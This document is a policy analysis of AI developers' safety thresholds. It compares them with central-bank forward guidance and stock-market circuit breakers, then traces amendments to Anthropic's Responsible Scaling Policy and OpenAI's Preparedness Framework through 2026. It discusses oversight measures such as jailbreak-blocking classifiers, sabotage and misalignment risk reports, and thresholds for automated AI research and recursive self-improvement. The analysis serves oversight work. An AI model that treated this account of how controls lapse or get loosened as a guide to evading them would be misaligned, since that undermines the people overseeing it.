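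### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

A central bank that promises low interest rates can give no end point, set an end date or tie the promise to an economic condition. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) reviews earlier examples of all three. On 7 August 2013 the Bank chose a condition, saying it intended not to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Like an if-then commitment in AI, this promise did not require the Bank to know when the condition would be met.

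People still wanted to know when rates would rise. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* calculated that reaching 7 percent would take about 750,000 more jobs. The Bank's forecast implied a wait of about three years. But official figures published on 22 January 2014 showed unemployment at 7.1 percent for the three months to November, so seven-eighths of the fall to 7 percent had happened in six months.

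The unemployment figure was accurate, so neither a second reading nor a wider gap between lines would have helped. Unemployment had stopped being a reliable sign that interest rates needed to rise. Output per worker was weaker than the Bank had expected, so employers hired more people to produce the same amount, and wages were still growing slowly. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with guidance based on a range of indicators. It estimated that the economy had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP and said there was room to use up more of it before raising rates. Unemployment fell below 7 percent in the figures published that April. The Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017, after cutting it in 2016.

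The threshold's damage was limited because reaching it committed the Bank to reconsider interest rates without requiring it to raise them. *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, explains that the Bank "would not consider raising" the rate before unemployment reached 7 percent. If the rule had required an increase at that point, rates would have risen in spring 2014, more than three years before the Bank considered an increase justified.

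The Bank had also listed three "knockouts" that would end the promise early: a forecast of inflation at 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, signs that people no longer expected low inflation in the medium term, and a threat to financial stability that other regulators couldn't contain. These did not compel a rate increase either, and the Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) says there was "no presumption" of an immediate one. All three guarded against keeping rates low for too long. Unemployment instead fell quickly while the case for low rates remained, a situation the knockouts did not cover.

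The US Federal Reserve had a similar experience. In December 2012 it said it would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and inflation remained under control. It dropped the threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. Mainly Macro's *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013) compares the Fed's policy with the Bank of England's and notes that the Bank added the condition about financial stability.

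Both central banks amended their rules just before reaching the threshold, timing that makes an AI developer's amendment look suspicious. The banks' amendments seem fair because neither bank escaped an obligation, as the old rules would not have required them to raise rates. Both would probably have agreed in advance that a fall in unemployment without pressure on wages or prices was no reason to raise rates. But the guidance had lost much of its value, since businesses that had planned around 7 percent now had to interpret a judgement about spare capacity.

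Whether an AI policy can safely use a threshold that only prompts reconsideration depends on what happens while the decision is pending. The Bank's interest rate stayed the same until the committee voted to change it. If a developer promises only to consider safeguards at a score of 70, its model stays unprotected until the developer decides. The policy could instead impose the safeguards at 70 and require reviewers to determine within, say, 60 days whether the score indicated danger. This leaves room for the kind of judgement the Bank needed, but protects people during the review. A second indicator would help the reviewers, as wages helped the Bank interpret unemployment. In the biology case, they could compare the written test with a trial of what novices can do in a laboratory.

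### China's four-day trading rule

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall in prices, to give investors time to gather information before they sell. China introduced one in January 2016, after a market crash the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 major companies fell 5 percent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

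On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index crossed both lines. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that it reached the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it crossed both again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

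A spokesman for China's market regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Investors had other reasons to sell. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that shares had fallen 12 percent since the end of December in Shanghai and 7 percent in Hong Kong, which had no such rule. The larger fall in Shanghai fits the view that the trading halts worsened the slump, but the two markets differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

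### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

Chen and his co-authors built a model to show how a halt could cause the selling it was supposed to prevent. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how much a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the two groups think the shares are worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

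While the market is closed, the optimists can't sell, however bad the news gets. They could lose everything if they held shares bought with borrowed money, so they have to sell those shares before the closure, and the price has to fall until the pessimists will buy them. Suppose the optimists have nine-tenths of the wealth and value a share at 100, while the pessimists value it at 95. With the market open, the price is about 99.5. At the moment of closure it has to be 95, even though the pessimists have only a tenth of the wealth.

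The optimists know this, so they start selling as the price nears the line. The same bad news then moves the price further than it would without a circuit breaker, which makes the price more likely to reach the line. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the 2017 version of the model, daily volatility never exceeds about 3.2 percent without a circuit breaker. With a line at 5 percent, volatility reaches 6 percent if the price hits the line early in the day and 4.5 percent if it does so late, when less time remains for investors to be trapped.

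A regulator that chooses a threshold from past prices will underestimate how often the market will cross it, because investors behaved differently before the rule existed. In the model, this error is worst for tight thresholds. The circuit breaker does help by making days with a price range over 6.5 percent less common, but it makes days with a range of 4.5 to 6.5 percent more common. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that the overall effect on investors' welfare can be good or bad, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

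### The US halts of March 2020

The United States introduced circuit breakers in 1988, and they had halted trading on five days by the end of March 2020. One of those days was in October 1997, when the US thresholds were almost the same as the ones China chose 18 years later. The table compares the three cases. Its US figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

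| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 350 points (4.5%) | 5% | 7% |
| Length of the first halt | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Second line | 550 points (about 7%) | 7% | 13% |
| Effect of crossing the second line | Market closed for the day, because it was the last hour | Market closed for the day | Another 15-minute halt |
| Time from reopening to the second line | 24 minutes | 7 minutes on 4 January | Never reached |

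After 1997, people in the industry generally thought the thresholds for halting trading had been too low and too close together, and that this may have increased selling once trading resumed. China adopted a similar design anyway and had a similar result.

In March 2020 the US stock market fell more than 7 percent below the previous day's close on four days, triggering a trading halt each time. It fell further after each halt, to as much as 12.2 percent below the previous close on 16 March, but never reached the next threshold of 13 percent. On another day it fell 6.1 percent and then rebounded. The working group of exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies, advised by trading firms, concluded that neither threshold had drawn prices toward it. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, which closes the market for the day, because prices have never come close enough to it.

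This evidence is fairly good for the 13 percent line but weaker for the 7 percent line. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after overnight news had already pushed share futures down to their own limit, so there was little time for a rush to develop in the shares themselves. The model also assumes that the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as under China's 7 percent rule. Investors have much less to fear from a 15-minute halt when prices must fall another 13 points before the market closes for the day.

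Other studies of US trading disagree about the magnet effect. MIT Sloan's account of the published paper describes data on share futures from 2013 to 2020, in which prices became more volatile as the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, and increasingly so near it. But a market near a threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls usually come with high volatility, with or without a circuit breaker. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts, which is evidence against a rush to trade before a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market after first making trading conditions worse. The evidence points more clearly to a magnet effect in China, where *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and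 the magnet effect of circuit breakers* finds one in share futures when a halt was imminent.

Even a halt that does no harm may be unnecessary. Chen told MIT Sloan that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold for a halt in March 2020, and he recommends looking for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) finds that prices tend to overshoot around shorter halts in US share futures that begin just after the release of economic data. A rule based only on the size of a price move can't distinguish a sensible response to news from panic.

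The US trading-halt thresholds also became tighter without anyone amending them. In 1988 regulators set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points, which was then 12 percent of the index. By October 1997 the index had risen so much that 250 points was only about 3 percent. An amendment had raised the threshold to 350 points by then, but this was still much tighter than the original. Exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, and lowered them to 7, 13 and 20 in 2012, two years after a sudden 9 percent crash had failed to trigger a halt. Fixed compute thresholds for AI instead become looser as training methods improve.

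### Spacing the lines of an AI trigger

A company close to triggering a pause has a reason to start its next training run or release its model early. Its fear of a pause doesn't make the model itself more dangerous, whereas traders who fear a halt can lower prices by selling. Setting two thresholds close together strengthens the incentive to rush, because a company that crosses the first knows the second is near.

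When two thresholds are close together, it is also hard to tell which ones a model has crossed. Suppose the developer in the invented biology case must add safeguards at a score of 70 percent and pause at 72. If the model's true rate is 71 percent, a 200-question test will put it at 72 or above about 41 percent of the time and below 70 about 35 percent of the time. Only one test in four will give the intended result, safeguards without a pause. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be several times the measurement error and should also allow for growth between reviews.

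The size of the response at each threshold also matters. The Basel buffer grows in small steps, so a bank gains little from staying just under any reading. Closing a market is all or nothing, which is why investors in the model rush to get out. A developer could raise some safeguards gradually as scores rise, for example by monitoring more conversations or restricting access to more of the riskiest features. It can't stop training gradually, so the threshold for a pause needs the widest margin and the strongest evidence that the danger is real.

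## Case record: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and no other AI developer has a longer record of working under its own triggers. By December 2026 it had amended the policy eight times. Over the same period it put a stronger status into effect twice, once for biological and chemical weapons and once for automated AI research, and lifted neither. Almost all the changes were to the rule itself, so counting only changes in status would make the policy look very steady.

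The policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to Anthropic's models at the time. ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more. Most of the reasons in the table come from Anthropic's changelog. The reason for version 3.1 comes from Anthropic's policy page, and those for versions 1.0 and 3.0 come from its post explaining the third version (Anthropic, 2026).

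| Version | Date | Main changes to the rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, three-month tests, sixfold buffer | New dangers could emerge quickly after anyone wrote a policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six-month tests, no fixed buffer, autonomy trigger reduced to a checkpoint, new threshold for AI research | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and nobody could predict a precise buffer |
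| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two, new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger was misuse by many users, not theft by a few employees |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Unilateral pause removed, company plans separated from advice to the industry, regular Risk Reports | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, safeguards that one company can't achieve alone |
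| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold measures progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons revised | To match the feared scenario more closely |
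| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold requires overall progress to speed up | A steady pace would not suggest a runaway process |

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Four of the eight amendments came between April and July 2026, about one every five weeks. Anthropic applies its thresholds in Risk Reports, which come out less often, every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight trust in the table. The new text can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The company's policy page links to marked-up copies of most of the smaller revisions, including all four from those months, but not of the larger revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0, for which readers needed them most.

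### Testing intervals and the sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Testers also had to set their warning threshold a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between rounds, this left a factor of 1.5 for measurement error and the time needed to install safeguards.

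In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported four lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on past observations and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

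The missing buffer is a bigger problem than the three days, which hardly matter. Without a buffer, a good result shows only that a model was below the danger level on the day of the test.

Version 2.0, which Anthropic published with these admissions, doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Testers instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and to estimate informally what further scaling would do. Each change is defensible, and a buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection. But a developer that tests half as often needs a wider buffer, and these changes made the buffer vaguer instead. The fourfold compute rule stayed in place, which limits the problem when compute grows quickly.

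The same version changed a trigger for ASL-3 into an early warning. Originally, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have automatically needed ASL-3. From October 2024, that ability led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that it did not by itself justify ASL-3. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more. One benchmark for the ability had been tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and by early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The tasks differ, but the original rule might well have required ASL-3 by then because of an ability that Anthropic no longer considered sufficient reason for it.

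### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first changed a status on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could give someone with basic technical training significant help with a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could.

Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This allowed it to leave the status, but was much less specific than an exit line. Nine months later, Anthropic explained why this had become so difficult to show. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the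 time such studies finish.

Version 3.0 and its successors have largely removed the option of returning to weaker protections. For models with this ability, Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to improve them over time. The provisional status became lasting because Anthropic amended the policy, and no evaluation had settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

The safeguards were ready partly because Anthropic had started early, publishing non-binding plans for them in October 2024, seven months before it switched them on. They combined access controls, classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. If installation took the full seven months, a developer testing every three months at ninefold growth would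 have needed a roughly sixfold buffer, as version 1.0 had required. Testing every six months would have raised that to about elevenfold. Anthropic already had some of the measures in place in 2024, so a hurried installation might have been faster.

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the scenario it feared, large numbers of people using an unguarded model, was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights.

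The company could have given that reason in 2023, and it doesn't mention the burden of compliance, so it passes the test of whether the developer would have written the exception in advance. The timing is harder to defend. If the policy had applied looser standards only to models whose training began after the change, Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard, and the amendment would have looked much less like a way to meet a deadline.

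A safeguard can also be officially in force without being applied everywhere it should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Counting flips or amendments would not reveal an eleven-month gap like this. The company now commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year, but the review doesn't cover how well the safeguards work.

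### Opus 4.6 and the third version

By February 2026 Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had crossed its AI research threshold. The lower of the two thresholds it had set in 2025, called AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

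Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do so for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That promise worked as an early-warning trigger with a simpler indicator, since comparing a new model with its predecessor is much easier than deciding whether the new model could replace a junior researcher. A false alarm also wastes little effort, since it only leads to a report. The report gave outsiders something to check, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy.

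Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole structure. It removed the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, and made analysis of misalignment, the risk that threshold had guarded against, part of every Risk Report. This resembles the standing buffer that bank regulators adopted after the pandemic, because the analysis no longer depends on anyone recognising the right moment for it.

The larger change was to the scaling commitment. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates measures the company plans to take by itself from more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that are not hard commitments. Anthropic will grade its own progress on them.

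Anthropic credited the old policy with some success. Its staff had built better classifiers to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous readings had left a weak public case for action by other companies or governments, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and higher levels might require security that one company could not achieve. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

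Anthropic met ASL-3 on its own and at what it called reasonable cost. It removed the old promise before keeping it became expensive, so nobody knows whether the promise would have held. The ambiguity Anthropic describes in test results somewhat weakens the hope in Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that a pause would have served as a warning. A pause over an unclear result might have persuaded few people. The ambiguity does not answer the critics' objection that a promise the company can withdraw is no commitment.

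Version 3.0 kept a conditional pause. Anthropic will delay if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors have made their own models safe, a second clause requires Anthropic to match their safeguards, and to delay if necessary.

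These clauses reverse the burden of proof used for ASL-3, where doubt about the model's biological weapons risk was enough to trigger the safeguards. Here, the pause does not apply if Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, and a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals will soon build. If Anthropic instead relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to a danger others already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

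The first Risk Report showed how much depends on the reviewer. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the small sample, coarse questions and framing made the answers weak evidence. In METR's experience, people rarely give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the report overlooked the chance of a large speedup well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

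### The automated research threshold

Anthropic has redefined this threshold more than any other. It created the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025 and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

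- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI abilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.
- The rate is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
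- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Under the July amendment, AI does not meet the second condition if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, good ideas might become harder to find, so that progress would fall to half its usual pace if AI tools did not keep it steady. AI would then be doubling the rate compared with a world without it, but progress would not visibly accelerate. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

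Doubling progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' output, which is why the April amendment mattered. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is the product of training compute and improvements in algorithms, and researchers affect only the second. In Anthropic's illustration, each grows threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means growing 81-fold a year. Without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three years of improvement at the usual rate.

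Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times at first and about ten times after several months, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

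If Cotra is roughly right, researchers' speed would change noticeably long before overall progress doubled, so it is an attractive early-warning indicator. But measuring it depends on self-reports, and in METR's 2025 trial programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### From "less than 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the period up to 15 July, one week after the latest redefinition. According to SiliconANGLE, the company found that it had not met the doubling threshold but was less confident of this than before. The table tracks the assessment after that report, using the comparison of the company's stock market listing filings from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

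| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Not met; acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | First public filing | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic had missed one in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress about twice as fast as before; a crossing by 15 July was plausible |
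| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

METR, which had seen the private version of the August report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. At 1.97, a year brings 23.6 months of ordinary progress. The threshold was 24 months, so Anthropic was about 11 days of progress short of it.

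In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

In its other document, METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work inside the company, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a range of likely values, there is a roughly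 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2.

The choice of method affected the estimate even more than sampling error did. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, and that adding recent internal models raised an earlier company estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025.

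Readers outside the company could check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic made no redactions to an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it could have vetoed the review. These reviewers had less access than METR's evaluators and worked only from the company's internal report.

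Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with the finding on Mythos 5.2, because the company's pace of progress can meet the threshold even if no single model does.

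The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The split leaves it unclear whether this requirement applies yet if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has.

Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The measures it had planned for this point include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats, ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal searches for jailbreaks. The security projects had already started by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met its goal for jailbreak searches on 6 October, almost three months early.

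None of the planned measures is an automatic pause, which probably made the declaration easier. Karnofsky had argued that dropping the pause would let Anthropic report danger more honestly. Nine months later, just before its stock market listing, the company declared a threshold met before its own models had shown it. That gives his view some support, but METR had just made the question public, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. Anthropic may also not have regarded the declaration as bad news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that recursive self-improvement was the company's core business plan. By contrast, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can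 build itself.

### Replaying 2026 with other settings

A buffer zone would have triggered the planned measures earlier. If the policy had set an early-warning line at an acceleration of 1.5, the figures in Anthropic's private August report would have been well past it, by METR's calculation. Full recording of development work and outside review could then have become mandatory in mid-August, but they were still under evaluation in November. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute would have grown about fourfold between 15 July and 10 November, using up two-thirds of the old sixfold buffer.

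A threshold of 1.5 might also have triggered too early, in response to the speedup of late 2025, which probably had other causes. That mistake would have had modest consequences, since these measures don't restrict customers or stop training. In the policy, Anthropic already acknowledges that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding measures might be sensible, but it had not added any by December.

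Requiring confirmation would have worked badly here. If the rule had required two measured readings above 2, the figures of 1.97 and 1.9 would both have fallen short, and the status would still be off. If it had required two consecutive Risk Reports to find the threshold met, the policy's schedule would have put the second no earlier than about mid-February 2027, and possibly as late as August. The second report would also have used much of the same benchmark data as the first. A better form of confirmation would be for an outside team to repeat the analysis with a method fixed beforehand, including which models count and which years form the baseline, because those choices moved the estimate by more than its distance from 2.

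The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to act before slow evidence arrived. They also tie the trigger directly to forecasts, and outside experts' forecasts have reversed twice in two years. The policy sets no criterion for when this threshold stops being met. If the company expected less from its next models in 2027, it could say it no longer met the threshold, even if none of its measurements had changed.

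An asymmetric rule would prevent that. Anthropic could enter the status based on an expectation but leave it based only on observations, for example after measured acceleration had stayed below 1.5 in two successive Risk Reports. If the measurement error were about the size of METR's, a true acceleration of 2 would produce a reading below 1.5 about one time in 30. Requiring new data before the second reading would make a mistaken exit even less likely.

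None of these settings would have prevented the repeated redefinitions. But if Anthropic had also reported results against the earlier wordings, including the 2025 threshold for entry-level research, readers could at least have seen whether the July change affected the August result. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to the 2 November filing, Anthropic was considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. If that update also changes the threshold, applying the new wording only to models whose training starts after the update would keep the November decision in force.

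## Case record: frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and has amended it far less often, with only one full revision, in April 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the framework's highest level, where the written rule includes a halt to development. The case lets outsiders see what a company does when such a rule is about to apply, which is rare.

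### Two versions of OpenAI's framework

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when OpenAI tested Astra.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Dangers | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
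| Action at high | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium; tighter security | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; tighter security |
| Action at critical | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard |
| Testing | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough | Before each major release, and at chosen points in development |
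| Reporting and review | Monthly risk report to leadership and the board | Review of the framework at least once a year |
| Clause about rivals | None | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

Under OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, release depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. Testers ran the same evaluations with and without safeguards, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with them. OpenAI later called this method flawed, and since 2025 it has judged a model's ability and its safeguards separately. This makes the trigger steadier, because safeguards no longer lower the score that determines whether the model needs them. However, the 2025 requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk lacks the definite target that the medium score provided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it "very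 unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replies that they had helped people think about how dangerous each model was. A medium rating could also have served as an early warning. Instead, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. This creates a buffer before the threshold, but OpenAI does not specify how large it is.

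OpenAI's old rule called for testing each time effective compute doubled, which happens about every four months if effective compute grows ninefold a year and about every two months if it grows 81-fold. OpenAI now tests before releases instead, which makes sense for dangers that come from users. This fits the critical level less well, because that level concerns models still in development, and OpenAI decides which unfinished versions to test.

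Some of the new wording made the triggers more stable or more sensitive. OpenAI now measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model cannot drop below the threshold because a rival has released something equally good, as it could under Meta's "uniquely enable" standard. OpenAI also lowered its critical cyber threshold. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but since 2025 it has only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI did not change the second route to the threshold, which is to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

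Under OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, a model is critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), "sustainably for several months". If "several months" means three, about three generations of models would arrive before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted. OpenAI calls this sustained speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading indicator that needs no waiting period, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

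### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk or critical-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

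Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. The last condition alone would let OpenAI lower its own rate to 61 percent. The condition about overall risk would probably rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. The clause also has no rule for restoring the earlier level of safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws its model.

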